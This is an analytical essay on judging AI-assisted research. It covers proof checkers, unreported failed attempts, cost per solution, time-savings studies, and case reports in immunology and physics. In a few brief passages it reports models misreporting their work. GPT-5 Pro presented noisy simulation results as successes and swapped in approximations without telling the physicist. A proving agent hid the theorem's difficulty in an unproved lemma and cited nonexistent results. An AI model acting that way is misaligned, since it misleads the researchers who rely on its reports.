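Having a model read ordinary proofs first is the obvious way to save experts' time. Barkallah and colleagues turned their 16 clear cases into a benchmark to test how well this works. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed and three were correct, and the referees had identified 24 distinct errors. A checker got credit for finding an error only if it explained what was wrong as well as where.

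The researchers compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to check proofs. In the simpler method, the model read the whole proof and listed objections. In the other, the model first rewrote the proof as separate modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checked each module separately. Both methods also checked that the proof addressed the right problem, looked up cited definitions and searched for counterexamples, much as a human specialist would.

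| Method | Share of the referees' errors found | Share of objections that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, one run | 54% | 76% |
| Separate modules, one run | 66% | 77% |

These shares correspond to about 13 and 16 of the 24 errors. With more runs, the modular method reached 71%, or about 17.

The difference between the methods is therefore about three errors, on proofs chosen because the referees had agreed about them. Harder cases might give different results. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors and decided which objections matched that list. An objection that no referee had raised counted as a false alarm, although the referees could have missed a real error. The share of flawed proofs, 13 of 16, is not the AI systems' failure rate, because the selection left out so many of their solutions.

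The same team ran another test on 100 mathematics papers containing errors that the authors had later corrected. With either method, the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have been correct.

Rerunning the whole-proof method on the First Proof solutions found almost no additional errors. As with repeated literature searches, ten reports of no errors from the same model are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

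### Mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a checker called OSVerify that separates looking for errors from judging them. One component divides the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists anything suspicious in each. Another takes one suspicion at a time, with access to the full proof, and decides whether it is unfounded, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It judges each suspicion repeatedly, and OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any one suspicion are "serious".

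Confirming an error should be easier than finding one. On First Proof solutions, the same model scored 0.90 when judging specific suspected errors and 0.68 when judging whole proofs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The team then ran OSVerify, with a stronger model, on 11 preprints from OpenAI's October release, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 survived revision. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, names some of the preprints' subjects, including Kakeya sets in four dimensions and unit distances in the plane.

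The mistakes were more than misprints, but they didn't invalidate the main theorems. Nie and colleagues say that fixing them was important to make the statements and proofs correct. They describe the mistakes as a group and give no count of false alarms, so it isn't clear how many mistaken objections the experts had to read to confirm the valid ones. The 11 papers were also prominent, not a random sample of the release.

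Papers written by people also contain many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI research. The checker flagged an average of 5.9 errors per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, up from 3.8 in 2021. Experts reviewed 316 of the flagged errors and confirmed 263. These papers and errors differ from those in pure mathematics, but the results suggest that one mistake in each of 11 long papers is not unusual. The seriousness of the mistakes matters more than the number of papers that contain one.

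Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. Liu reports that OSVerify found a major error, missed by an AI reviewer, in an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof again.

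In a third case, a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory passed a human check and 12 rounds of AI checks using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested a fix. If each AI round had even an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it only once in 4,096 times. Either the chance was very low or the rounds tended to miss the same thing. OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, one of the models used in the failed checks, so OSVerify's way of organising the search probably helped.

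### When the checker has a stake in the result

Liu helped develop OSVerify and is an author of the Manin paper. He and a coauthor had posed one of three conjectures that OSVerify helped prove, and he wrote up its proof. Nie and colleagues report that human experts confirmed all three proofs, and Liu describes his own notes as biased. Still, the people who built the tool choose which successes to report.

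An expert who has guided a model through a proof knows the argument better than a referee would, but can easily overlook a faulty step, because they already know what it is meant to show. Gowers had the expertise to spot the mistake in GPT-5's false counterexample, but he believed the counterexample until he wrote up the episode. An outside reader is useful partly because they haven't spent hours following and accepting the model's reasoning.

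Experts employed by the developer also have a financial interest in the result. This can affect the result even when everyone is honest, because a company can stop checking once a proof looks right. After the first round of First Proof, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company had first thought one proof was correct but later changed its mind.

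Outside experts help, but it matters how they became involved. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes mathematicians who had written commentaries for OpenAI on its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. One of them, Thomas Bloom, had publicly accused the company of misrepresentation seven months earlier. He had little reason to flatter it, so his approval is better evidence than an employee's. The evidence would be stronger still if someone other than the developer chose the reviewers and published whatever they found.

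An expert checking a proof outside their own field can follow every line and still not know that a cited theorem needs an extra condition, or that specialists have known the result for years. Feng's team could consult specialists, but many people can't. Tao writes that Bloom's site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has vouched for a substantial number of them. In several cases, he writes, the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

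Authors stake their reputations on the result, which is a real safeguard because it gives them a reason to look for errors and correct them, but it doesn't give them the ability to see a mistake. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts for its ten proofs of August 2026, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepts responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty October manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others, but readers already had the faulty papers by then.

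Authors can also publish their full transcripts, though somebody still has to check the final proof. Many companies publish less than this. OpenAI released an account of how the model had found the ten proofs, but Willison points out that the model reconstructed this account from reasoning that OpenAI didn't publish. He also wanted to see the prompts.

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk about it. He would apply this test even to proofs that Lean has verified. A talk wouldn't catch every error, but someone who had only put their name on the paper would struggle to answer questions about it.

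### More proofs than readers

Too few people can apply such standards. Even at one week per manuscript, a specialist would need about 14 years to read the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. Tao expects a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs are produced faster than people can verify, explain or referee them.

Checking a proof can also take nearly as much effort as finding one. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that the experts who worked through the unit distance proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She thinks they hadn't looked because they believed the conjecture. Cohn adds that AI proofs can be exceptionally unpleasant to go through, and that mathematicians get less credit for improving someone else's discovery than for making one.

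Automatic filters can reduce the load. Let p be the fraction of submitted proofs that are correct, c the fraction of flawed proofs that a filter rejects, and m the fraction of correct proofs that it rejects by mistake. For each correct proof that gets through, experts then have to read this many proofs on average:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − m))

Suppose that one proof in 20 is correct, so experts with no filter read 20 proofs for each correct one. Nie and colleagues tested several filters on First Proof solutions, using a deliberately weak model and allowing each filter to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. With m at that limit, their results give these figures:

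| Filter | Flawed proofs rejected | Proofs read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Majority-style voting by 16 readings | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The test had only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allowed each filter to reject just one of them. The researchers also set the rejection thresholds using the same proofs, which probably makes the filters look better than they would on new ones. Stronger models should reject more of the flawed proofs. But even with the best filter in this test, experts would read seven or eight flawed proofs for every correct one, all with mistakes the filter had missed.

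## Failed attempts, costs and time that case reports leave out

Published accounts of a model's successful proof usually leave out the flawed proofs that the expert also checked. Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without a record of the failures, readers can't work out how often a model succeeds, what a success costs or how much of an expert's time it saves.

### One success among many attempts

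If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 2% and N is 100, that chance is about 87%. A company that makes 100 such attempts will probably have at least one success to announce, even though the model fails 98% of the time on average.

An announced success doesn't by itself distinguish a weak model from a much better one. A weak model given 100 attempts can be more likely to produce a newsworthy success than a model that succeeds half the time but gets only one attempt.

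If 100 people each try one problem and only the successful ones write about it, every account can be accurate while the collection is badly misleading. Tao (2026) pointed out in a January Mastodon post that people who make no progress have little incentive to say so, and that when they do, their reports are less likely to go viral.

The calculation changes if the attempts aren't independent. If a model always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest, one attempt at each of 100 random problems still produces at least one success about 87% of the time, but 100 attempts at a single random problem produce any success only 2% of the time. Real models are somewhere between this case and full independence, so an account should give both the number of problems and the number of attempts at each.

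In his post, Tao recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successful and failed attempts at open problems. He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". Even a rate that low can produce a long list of solutions, because over 600 problems were open at the time. One or two percent of them would be roughly six to twelve, mostly the easier ones.

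Failed human attempts are also hard to count. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. The time a problem has been open is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless we know who worked on it.

Developers sometimes mention failures without counting them. Zheng and colleagues, who built the system that Lackenby used, gave it to "a small number" of mathematicians and described several successes. They acknowledged that other users found it less effective for their work but did not say how many, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

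### The Gemini sweep of 700 problems

The best example of full reporting is the January 2026 study by Feng and colleagues, which covers every problem they tried, not just the ones they solved. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Passed by Aletheia's checking component | 212 | 30% |
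| Left after a quick review by mathematicians | 27 | 4% |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Aletheia's own checker had passed all 200, but 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct.

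In five of the 13 successes, Aletheia found a solution already in print. In four more, it produced a proof, but people later found an earlier one. Of the remaining four problems, it fully solved 652 and 1051 and solved one part each of 654 and 1040.

The paper's abstract originally counted five of the 13 solutions as new and eight as coming from the literature, but the version of 5 February 2026 counts four and nine. As with the earlier reductions, the number of new solutions fell because of existing literature, not because of an error in the mathematics. Four is the latest figure, and *LeanMarathon* still cited it in June.

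The team's experts judged that none of these four solutions would make a research paper by itself. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team considered only problem 1051 slightly non-trivial and of some broader interest.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought its appeal to "standard comparison theorems" was too vague for such an important step. They never agreed, so the paper uses a proof from another run, and the team planned to release both. Someone who saw only the second proof would not know that experts had disagreed about the first.

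The sweep may also have missed correct answers, because people reviewed only what Aletheia's checker had passed. Any correct solutions to the other 488 problems went uncounted. The count of 13 is therefore a minimum for what the model got right, though it fairly reflects what the whole procedure delivered.

### Nine of 353 formal statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues reported a similar sweep in May 2026, in which Lean did most of the checking. Their agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library. In each episode of a search, a model revised a proof in response to Lean's error messages, and each search stopped after 3,000 episodes. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. Experts confirmed after each solution that the formal statement matched the original conjecture, but nobody had to read hundreds of doubtful proofs.

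Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, and that only four of these were unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and a variant of problem 138, but both problems remain open. The answer to problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density".

The results of 9 of 353 and 13 of 700 don't show which system is better, because Aletheia's 13 include solutions that it found in the literature, and the two sweeps used different models, budgets and sets of problems. Volunteers had chosen which problems to formalise without trying to make them a representative sample.

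Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best failed attempts on a random sample of problems. The agent often put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other attempts it relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Mathematicians using a similar model can check for both problems, but they would not learn about them from an account of the nine successes.

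Success rates also vary with the task. The same agent proved 44 of the 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 9%.

The success rate can be much higher when small improvements count. In 2025, four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites computer programs to find better solutions, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. This 34% rate of small improvements can't be compared with a 2% success rate at proving conjectures.

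### The price of a solution

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of their Erdős solutions at a few hundred dollars per problem. They acknowledge that the full cost of discovery was higher, because they also had to run the agent on all the problems it failed to solve.

The full cost per solution is the total spending divided by the number of solutions. For illustration, if each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine statements. The true figure could be higher because failed searches continue until they reach the limit. The same calculation for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark gives up to about $10,000 per solution.

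Leaving out failures can also distort a comparison between systems. *h1* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system of the same name, uses the cost of successful searches to allow comparison with the results of Tsoukalas and colleagues, and states that this isn't the total cost. The two papers share six problems, but the cost comparison covers only five. Every h1 attempt at the sixth, problem 125, ran into time limits in Lean, so there was no successful search to include, and the failure didn't affect h1's apparent cost. The paper gives success rates for all six problems, which readers need to see alongside the costs.

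Tsoukalas and colleagues later tested a much simpler agent on the nine statements, and it solved all of them, though at a higher cost on the hardest. This is good evidence that the elaborate design was often unnecessary. But the comparison favours the elaborate agent, because it had already solved all nine, and the test left out any statements that only the simple agent could have solved.

### Estimates without a comparison group

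Experts often say that a model saved them time. Gowers thought that GPT-5 had saved him one to three hours on a lemma, and *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* concludes that AI tools "greatly sped up the research process". A specialist can estimate the time saved better than an outsider can, but still has to imagine how long the work would have taken without the model, because nobody did it that way.

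*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) contrasts the roughly six months a doctoral student would typically need to build and evaluate a set of multiple-choice questions with the about ten days it took a researcher using AI. The paper calls the contrast illustrative, and AI alone doesn't explain the difference. The researcher already had the necessary expertise, while the imagined student writes all the code by hand. A fairer comparison would be with the same researcher working without AI.

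The answer options in a survey can also affect the results. For *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 scientists who had worked on a climate assessment estimated how many hours their contributions would have taken without AI, then chose a speedup from a list. The list had four sizes of speedup, starting at "2x–3x faster", but only one option for being slower. It had no option between no speedup and twice as fast, so a scientist who had worked 30% faster couldn't report that.

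The time saved by using a language model can't be calculated for a result the researcher would never have reached alone. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method devised by Yurii Nesterov in 1983 always converges. He told Quanta Magazine that he had covered ground "much more quickly than I could do on my own". A simplified version took him about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. But he had tried the problem several times before without solving it, so he may never have found the proof without ChatGPT.

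The mathematician Geordie Williamson told the magazine that he can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that two years earlier would have taken two weeks, and added that "most of the time it doesn't work". If he would otherwise have skipped most of these experiments, the speedup lets him do more of them rather than saving him two weeks on each.

### Controlled studies of people using AI

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) is the closest controlled study to everyday mathematical work, but it had only seven participants. They translated mathematical problems and their proofs into Lean, each doing three problems with any tools they liked and three without. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalisation by 30 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 10 to 50.

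The effect on time was much less certain. People took an estimated seven minutes or so longer with the tools, but the interval ran from 44 minutes less to 57 minutes more, so the result is consistent with either a large saving or a large loss. The study used 2025 tools, from before coding agents became popular, and most participants were graduate or postdoctoral researchers, not expert mathematicians. One participant, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, left most of the work to AI and solved only one of the six problems.

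*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that measured revisions to about 31,000 preprints. In 2024, half of the researchers who wrote them received comments generated by a language model. This group posted 12.55% more revisions within a month than the others, an increase of only 0.005 revisions per paper because few researchers revised so soon. The trial didn't measure how long the revisions took or whether AI saved anyone time.

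*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with novices in a laboratory. Access to language models did not help them complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that this result isn't very informative. Access did reduce the time and number of attempts needed for one task, growing cells. Neither this trial nor the other two studies timed specialists working on their own research problems, as they do in most expert-verified demonstrations.

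There is better evidence from software development. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

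*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a later analysis of the same tasks, found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on which average is used. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because a developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. An average slowdown therefore neither contradicts nor confirms a developer's claim that AI helped with a particular task.

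METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

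The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about mathematics in late 2026, because the tools are much better now and fixing a program one knows well is very different from looking for a new idea. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because they got even the direction of the effect wrong on familiar tasks that took an hour or two. A mathematician who says that an unfamiliar proof would have taken three days has much less to go on. METR (2026) still uses surveys, which it calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would be impractical to study in other ways.

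The second trial's difficulties may also affect any future trial in mathematics. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, estimates that he spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. Someone like him might not agree to work on half of his problems without it.

### Time spent checking

Even a correct estimate of the time that a model saved on one problem leaves out the time an expert spent on its failures. Let T be the number of hours a task takes without the model, c the hours needed to prompt the model and check its output, and p the chance that the output is right. If the expert always tries the model first and does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is:

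c + (1 − p)T

Trying a model first saves time on average only if prompting and checking take less time than the task would take without the model, multiplied by the model's chance of success. For a ten-hour task that takes an hour to prompt and check, the model must succeed more than 10% of the time. If it succeeds 2% of the time, an expert with 50 such tasks can expect to spend 50 hours on prompting and checking and avoid ten hours of other work, a net loss of 40 hours. A case report on the one success would show only that a ten-hour task took one hour. If the model succeeds half the time, the average time per task falls from ten hours to six.

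A failed answer can still be useful, and experts sometimes miss mistakes, but the formula allows for neither. Ryu could use partial results from ChatGPT's incorrect proofs, which reduced the loss from those failures. An unnoticed mistake adds to the loss, possibly by a great deal if other people build on it.

Lijo therefore argues that time saved should be considered alongside the additional errors that go undetected. For example, if AI saves two hours per proof and lets through one more error in every 20 proofs, it saves 40 hours per additional error. It is worth using only if each such error does less harm than losing 40 hours of work. This may well be true for a routine calculation in a draft, but it is less likely for a lemma that other papers will cite.

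Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. Lijo calculates that if experts review every GPT-5 output on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the speedup can't exceed 3.6 times however fast the model is, because review alone takes about 28% of the time needed to do the task by hand.

Few accounts record how long checking took. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which describes a counterexample concerning a standard machine-learning algorithm, is a partial exception. According to its log, GPT-5.4 Pro spent 12 and a half hours on 21 verification responses, an average of almost 36 minutes each, compared with about 26 minutes for responses that explored ideas. The log doesn't record how long the researchers spent reading, and they also organised the work by hand, copying summaries from one model to another.

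In the Gemini sweep, people had to review 212 answers to get 13 useful ones, or about 16 for each useful answer and 53 for each apparently new solution. Feng and colleagues note that people who argue that AI is "accelerating science" often present only cases in which it was faster than a person, and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier proofs. Feng and colleagues are still optimistic that the balance between time saved and time spent will improve. Better models have probably improved it already by producing fewer wrong answers.

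### Case reports in medicine

Doctors have long published case reports on one or a few patients with an unusual illness or reaction. In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare form of pneumonia, in one of the first reports of what became known as AIDS. The report was valuable because other doctors learned from it that something unexpected was happening. But nobody could have used it to calculate how common the disease was, since the five men were included because they were ill.

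An expert-verified demonstration is valuable because it shows that a model can do a certain kind of task. GPT-5, for example, connected Zhivotovskiy's covers with approximate Pareto sets, which gave other mathematicians a reason to try similar queries. This result did not show how often those queries would succeed.

A demonstration is stronger than most medical case reports in one respect. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered anyway, so the report is weak evidence that the treatment worked. The correctness of a proof, by contrast, doesn't depend on how it was found. But a correct proof is still weak evidence that the model's help was necessary, because the expert might have found the proof without the model.

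Medical researchers register trials publicly before starting them, which makes it harder for disappointing results to go unreported. Mathematicians could similarly publish a list of problems before giving any of them to a model.

### What authors should report

In June 2026 a working group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose their use of language models, proof assistants and other software in a section on tools and computing resources. It also states that human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and citations, and that they should look for the sources behind a result and say so when they can't attribute it satisfactorily.

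The declaration also recommends that mathematical organisations insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements. This would help with some problems with company announcements, which often appear before outside experts have the information to evaluate a result.

But the declaration includes no specific request for authors to report failed attempts, prompts or transcripts, though its call to follow the principles of open science might cover prompts and transcripts. An author could name the model and state the computing used for the successful run, but still leave readers unable to calculate a success rate.

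Disclosure is already becoming more common. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 1,225 mathematics papers whose authors disclosed using AI to construct proofs between March and August 2026. In a smaller category, miscellaneous research assistance, the monthly number of papers rose from 15 to 118. These figures are good evidence that many mathematicians find the tools useful, but they don't measure how often the tools fail, because a mathematician who gets nothing from a model may have no paper in which to disclose the attempt. They also exclude authors who use AI covertly, which Tao considers the outcome to avoid "at all costs".

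Several of the missing items already have good precedents:

| What authors report | What readers can work out | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Every problem attempted, ideally listed in advance | The success rate | Feng and colleagues' count of all 700 problems |
| The number of runs per problem and how anyone chose among them | The chance of success in one run | Tsoukalas and colleagues' repeated runs on the nine solved statements |
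| Prompts, transcripts and human input | Who supplied the decisive step | Feng and colleagues' Human-AI Interaction Card |
| Spending on all attempts, including failures | The cost per solution | Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed budget |
| Expert hours spent prompting, checking and searching the literature | The net time saved | Only partial ones, such as the AdaBoost log of model time |

Tao also wants new venues for negative and partial results. A database such as Ivanisvili and Seven's can hold these results for problems that many people try, but most research questions interest only a few specialists and will never be in a shared catalogue.

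Researchers who report a single demonstration can help answer questions about failed attempts by briefly stating how many other papers they tried, whether none or a hundred. Bubeck, for example, stated that he had tried no other paper before the one on gradient descent.

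## Demonstrations in the natural sciences

A biologist can't tell whether a hypothesis is true by reading it closely, because the answer depends on what cells do. Scientists who vouch for a model's output therefore rely on other checks, which differ greatly in what they establish.

The weakest check is an expert's opinion that the hypothesis is plausible. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. The more a hypothesis resembled the scientists' own, the more probable they thought it was. This may be partly justified, since they had evidence for their own hypotheses, but a high rating may only reflect familiarity.

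Comparing the hypothesis with an unpublished result is a better test, because the model can get it wrong. A match is stronger evidence when fewer wrong answers would have looked equally good. Recomputing a derivation is more decisive, but it checks only whether a formula follows from its assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true. The best check on a claim about nature is an experiment run after the model has made its prediction, especially if another laboratory repeats it.

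### A figure from an immunology laboratory

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, mostly compared GPT-5 Pro's answers with results he already had. His account, in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, concerns T cells, a type of white blood cell. Years earlier, his laboratory had activated human T cells in the presence of 2-DG, a molecule that resembles glucose and interferes with the cells' use of it, and then washed the 2-DG out. Two weeks later, far more of the cells than usual were Th17 cells, which promote inflammation, and nobody knew why.

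Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure showing three markers of Th17 cells at several doses of 2-DG and in low glucose. He asked for mechanisms, conclusions and follow-up experiments. After 17 minutes, the model reported that 2-DG had increased the share of cells with one marker 13-fold and the shares with the other two 16- to 20-fold. It also pointed out that low glucose had a weaker effect than 2-DG, which suggested that a lack of energy was not the whole explanation.

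2-DG also disrupts N-linked glycosylation, the process by which cells attach sugar chains to proteins. Many proteins on the cell's surface need these chains to work properly, including the receptor for IL-2, a signal that makes T cells less likely to become Th17 cells. GPT-5 Pro first suggested that 2-DG had damaged this receptor, which weakened the IL-2 signal and let more Th17 cells develop. Unutmaz writes that this had not occurred to his team.

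The model listed three other mechanisms. The early lack of energy might have left a lasting mark on the cells' genes, 2-DG might have held back the other kinds of T cell, or it might have weakened the signal that activates T cells. Several of these could be true at once.

To separate the explanations, GPT-5 Pro suggested adding mannose, a sugar that restores glycosylation but not the use of glucose. The laboratory had already done this, and mannose had reversed the effect. Unutmaz writes that the result matched the model's prediction exactly, but the output he prints is a conditional statement that glycosylation is the cause if mannose reverses the effect and drugs that block only the use of glucose don't reproduce it. He acknowledges that the model may have had access to the result, because the laboratory had described the mannose experiment in a preprint.

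GPT-5 Pro also suggested blocking glycosylation directly and testing the IL-2 signal, neither of which the laboratory had done. The mannose result is good evidence that glycosylation matters, but the link to IL-2, which the team had not thought of, was still untested.

Unutmaz then uploaded a second unpublished figure, which showed that 2-DG sharply reduced PD-1 and LAG-3 in killer T cells. These two proteins restrain T cells from attacking cancer. Among cells that had never been exposed to an infection, the share with both proteins fell from about 94% to 0.8%. He asked the model to imagine turning such cells into CAR-T cells, which scientists engineer to attack a particular cancer, and to predict how an early dose of 2-DG would affect their ability to kill lymphoma cells.

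GPT-5 Pro predicted that killing would be similar or slightly lower after 24 hours, but that total killing would be higher after 72 hours. The laboratory had already run this experiment but not published it, and had found that 2-DG improved killing. Unutmaz calls the prediction nearly perfect and thinks GPT-5 Pro's contributions would merit co-authorship. He doesn't publish the data, so readers can't check the 24-hour prediction.

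### What a match with a known result shows

The CAR-T experiment could plausibly have shown more killing, less killing or no difference. The cells might have killed less because 2-DG weakens their activation, or the same amount because the 2-DG had been gone for two weeks. But more killing was the natural guess, since Unutmaz had just shown the model that 2-DG removes two restraints on killing.

Suppose a question has k equally plausible answers and only one is right. A model that guesses is right with probability 1/k, while one that understands the problem is right nearly every time. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model understood by at most k. If we start with a 50% probability that it understood, a correct answer raises this to 75% when there are three possible answers and to about 95% when there are 20. If the model may list four of the 20 and the expert gives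 credit when any of them is right, the 95% falls to about 83%.

The choice of question also matters, because experts like to ask about experiments that found an effect. Bao and colleagues tested 26 models, and all of them predicted "no effect" much less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. A model that nearly always predicts an effect will look perceptive if the expert only asks about experiments that had one. Unutmaz could have tested for this by including an experiment in which 2-DG had no effect.

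Hindsight makes the problem worse because once we know a result, the explanation that fits it seems obvious and we forget the others that would have seemed just as good. An expert can guard against this by writing down the possible answers, and what will count as a match, before asking the model. *SciPredict*, a benchmark in physics, biology and chemistry, does something similar by having models predict the outcomes of a fixed set of experiments published after March 2025.

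The GPT-5 collection has no such controls. Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* quotes the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who describes the collection as a series of case studies that lacks the detail needed to repeat the experiments and doesn't analyse what other approaches would have produced.

### Calculations about cosmic strings and fusion

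Lupsasca could check GPT-5 Pro's black hole symmetries against his own derivation, but Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, wanted a formula he had only partly derived. Loops of cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads left over from the early universe, would emit gravitational waves at a series of frequencies numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scherrer's simulations differed from earlier work on how quickly the power falls as n grows. After about six months, he had a formula for square loops and even n, in which the power is proportional to (ln(πn) + γ)/n², where γ is about 0.577.

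GPT-5 Pro's first attempt at odd n ran for hours until Scherrer stopped it. When he tried again and mentioned his earlier paper, the model took 40 minutes to derive the same formula for large odd n by a different method. Scherrer had expected this answer from his simulations, and the agreement between the derivation and the simulations is good evidence that the formula is right, though not that cosmic strings exist.

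The model also supplied a correction for small n that was new to Scherrer, but it doesn't help much. At n = 1, the integral he had asked about is roughly 16.2. The formula for large n gives 21.6, and the correction lowers this only to 20.7.

Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used GPT-5 Pro to study a kind of fusion in which a hot spot ignites the colder, denser fuel around it. He wanted to know how the density should rise between the two regions for the burn to spread fastest. The model wrote the equations and the code for a simplified simulation. Spears then spent hours finding useful settings and rejecting bad results that the model had presented as successes, some of which were pure noise. The model also replaced detailed calculations with approximations without notifying him.

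In the best profiles, the density rose gently at first and then steeply. GPT-5 Pro explained this shape by balancing the heat from fusion and conduction against radiation and other losses, and derived a rule that came close to the simulation's results. Spears regards this agreement as a check that the model hasn't misled him. The check is weak, because the same model produced both the simulation and the theory, and it wrote the theory after the simulation's results were known.

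The check also seems to have missed an error. The printed equation for radiation loss multiplies the square of the density, in kilograms per cubic metre, by 3 × 10⁻³⁶. For fuel at 150 grams per cubic centimetre, this gives a loss on the order of 10⁻²⁵ watts per cubic metre. The constant would be reasonable if the density were the number of ions per cubic metre, which would make the loss more than 10⁵⁰ times larger. As printed, the simulation has practically no radiation loss, although the theory treats radiation as one of the main losses. The best profiles might survive a correction, but their agreement with the theory can't confirm its treatment of radiation.

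Spears estimates that he did six person-months of work in six hours, which he calls a speedup of about 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, the speedup would be 160.

### GPT-5 and a cloning protocol

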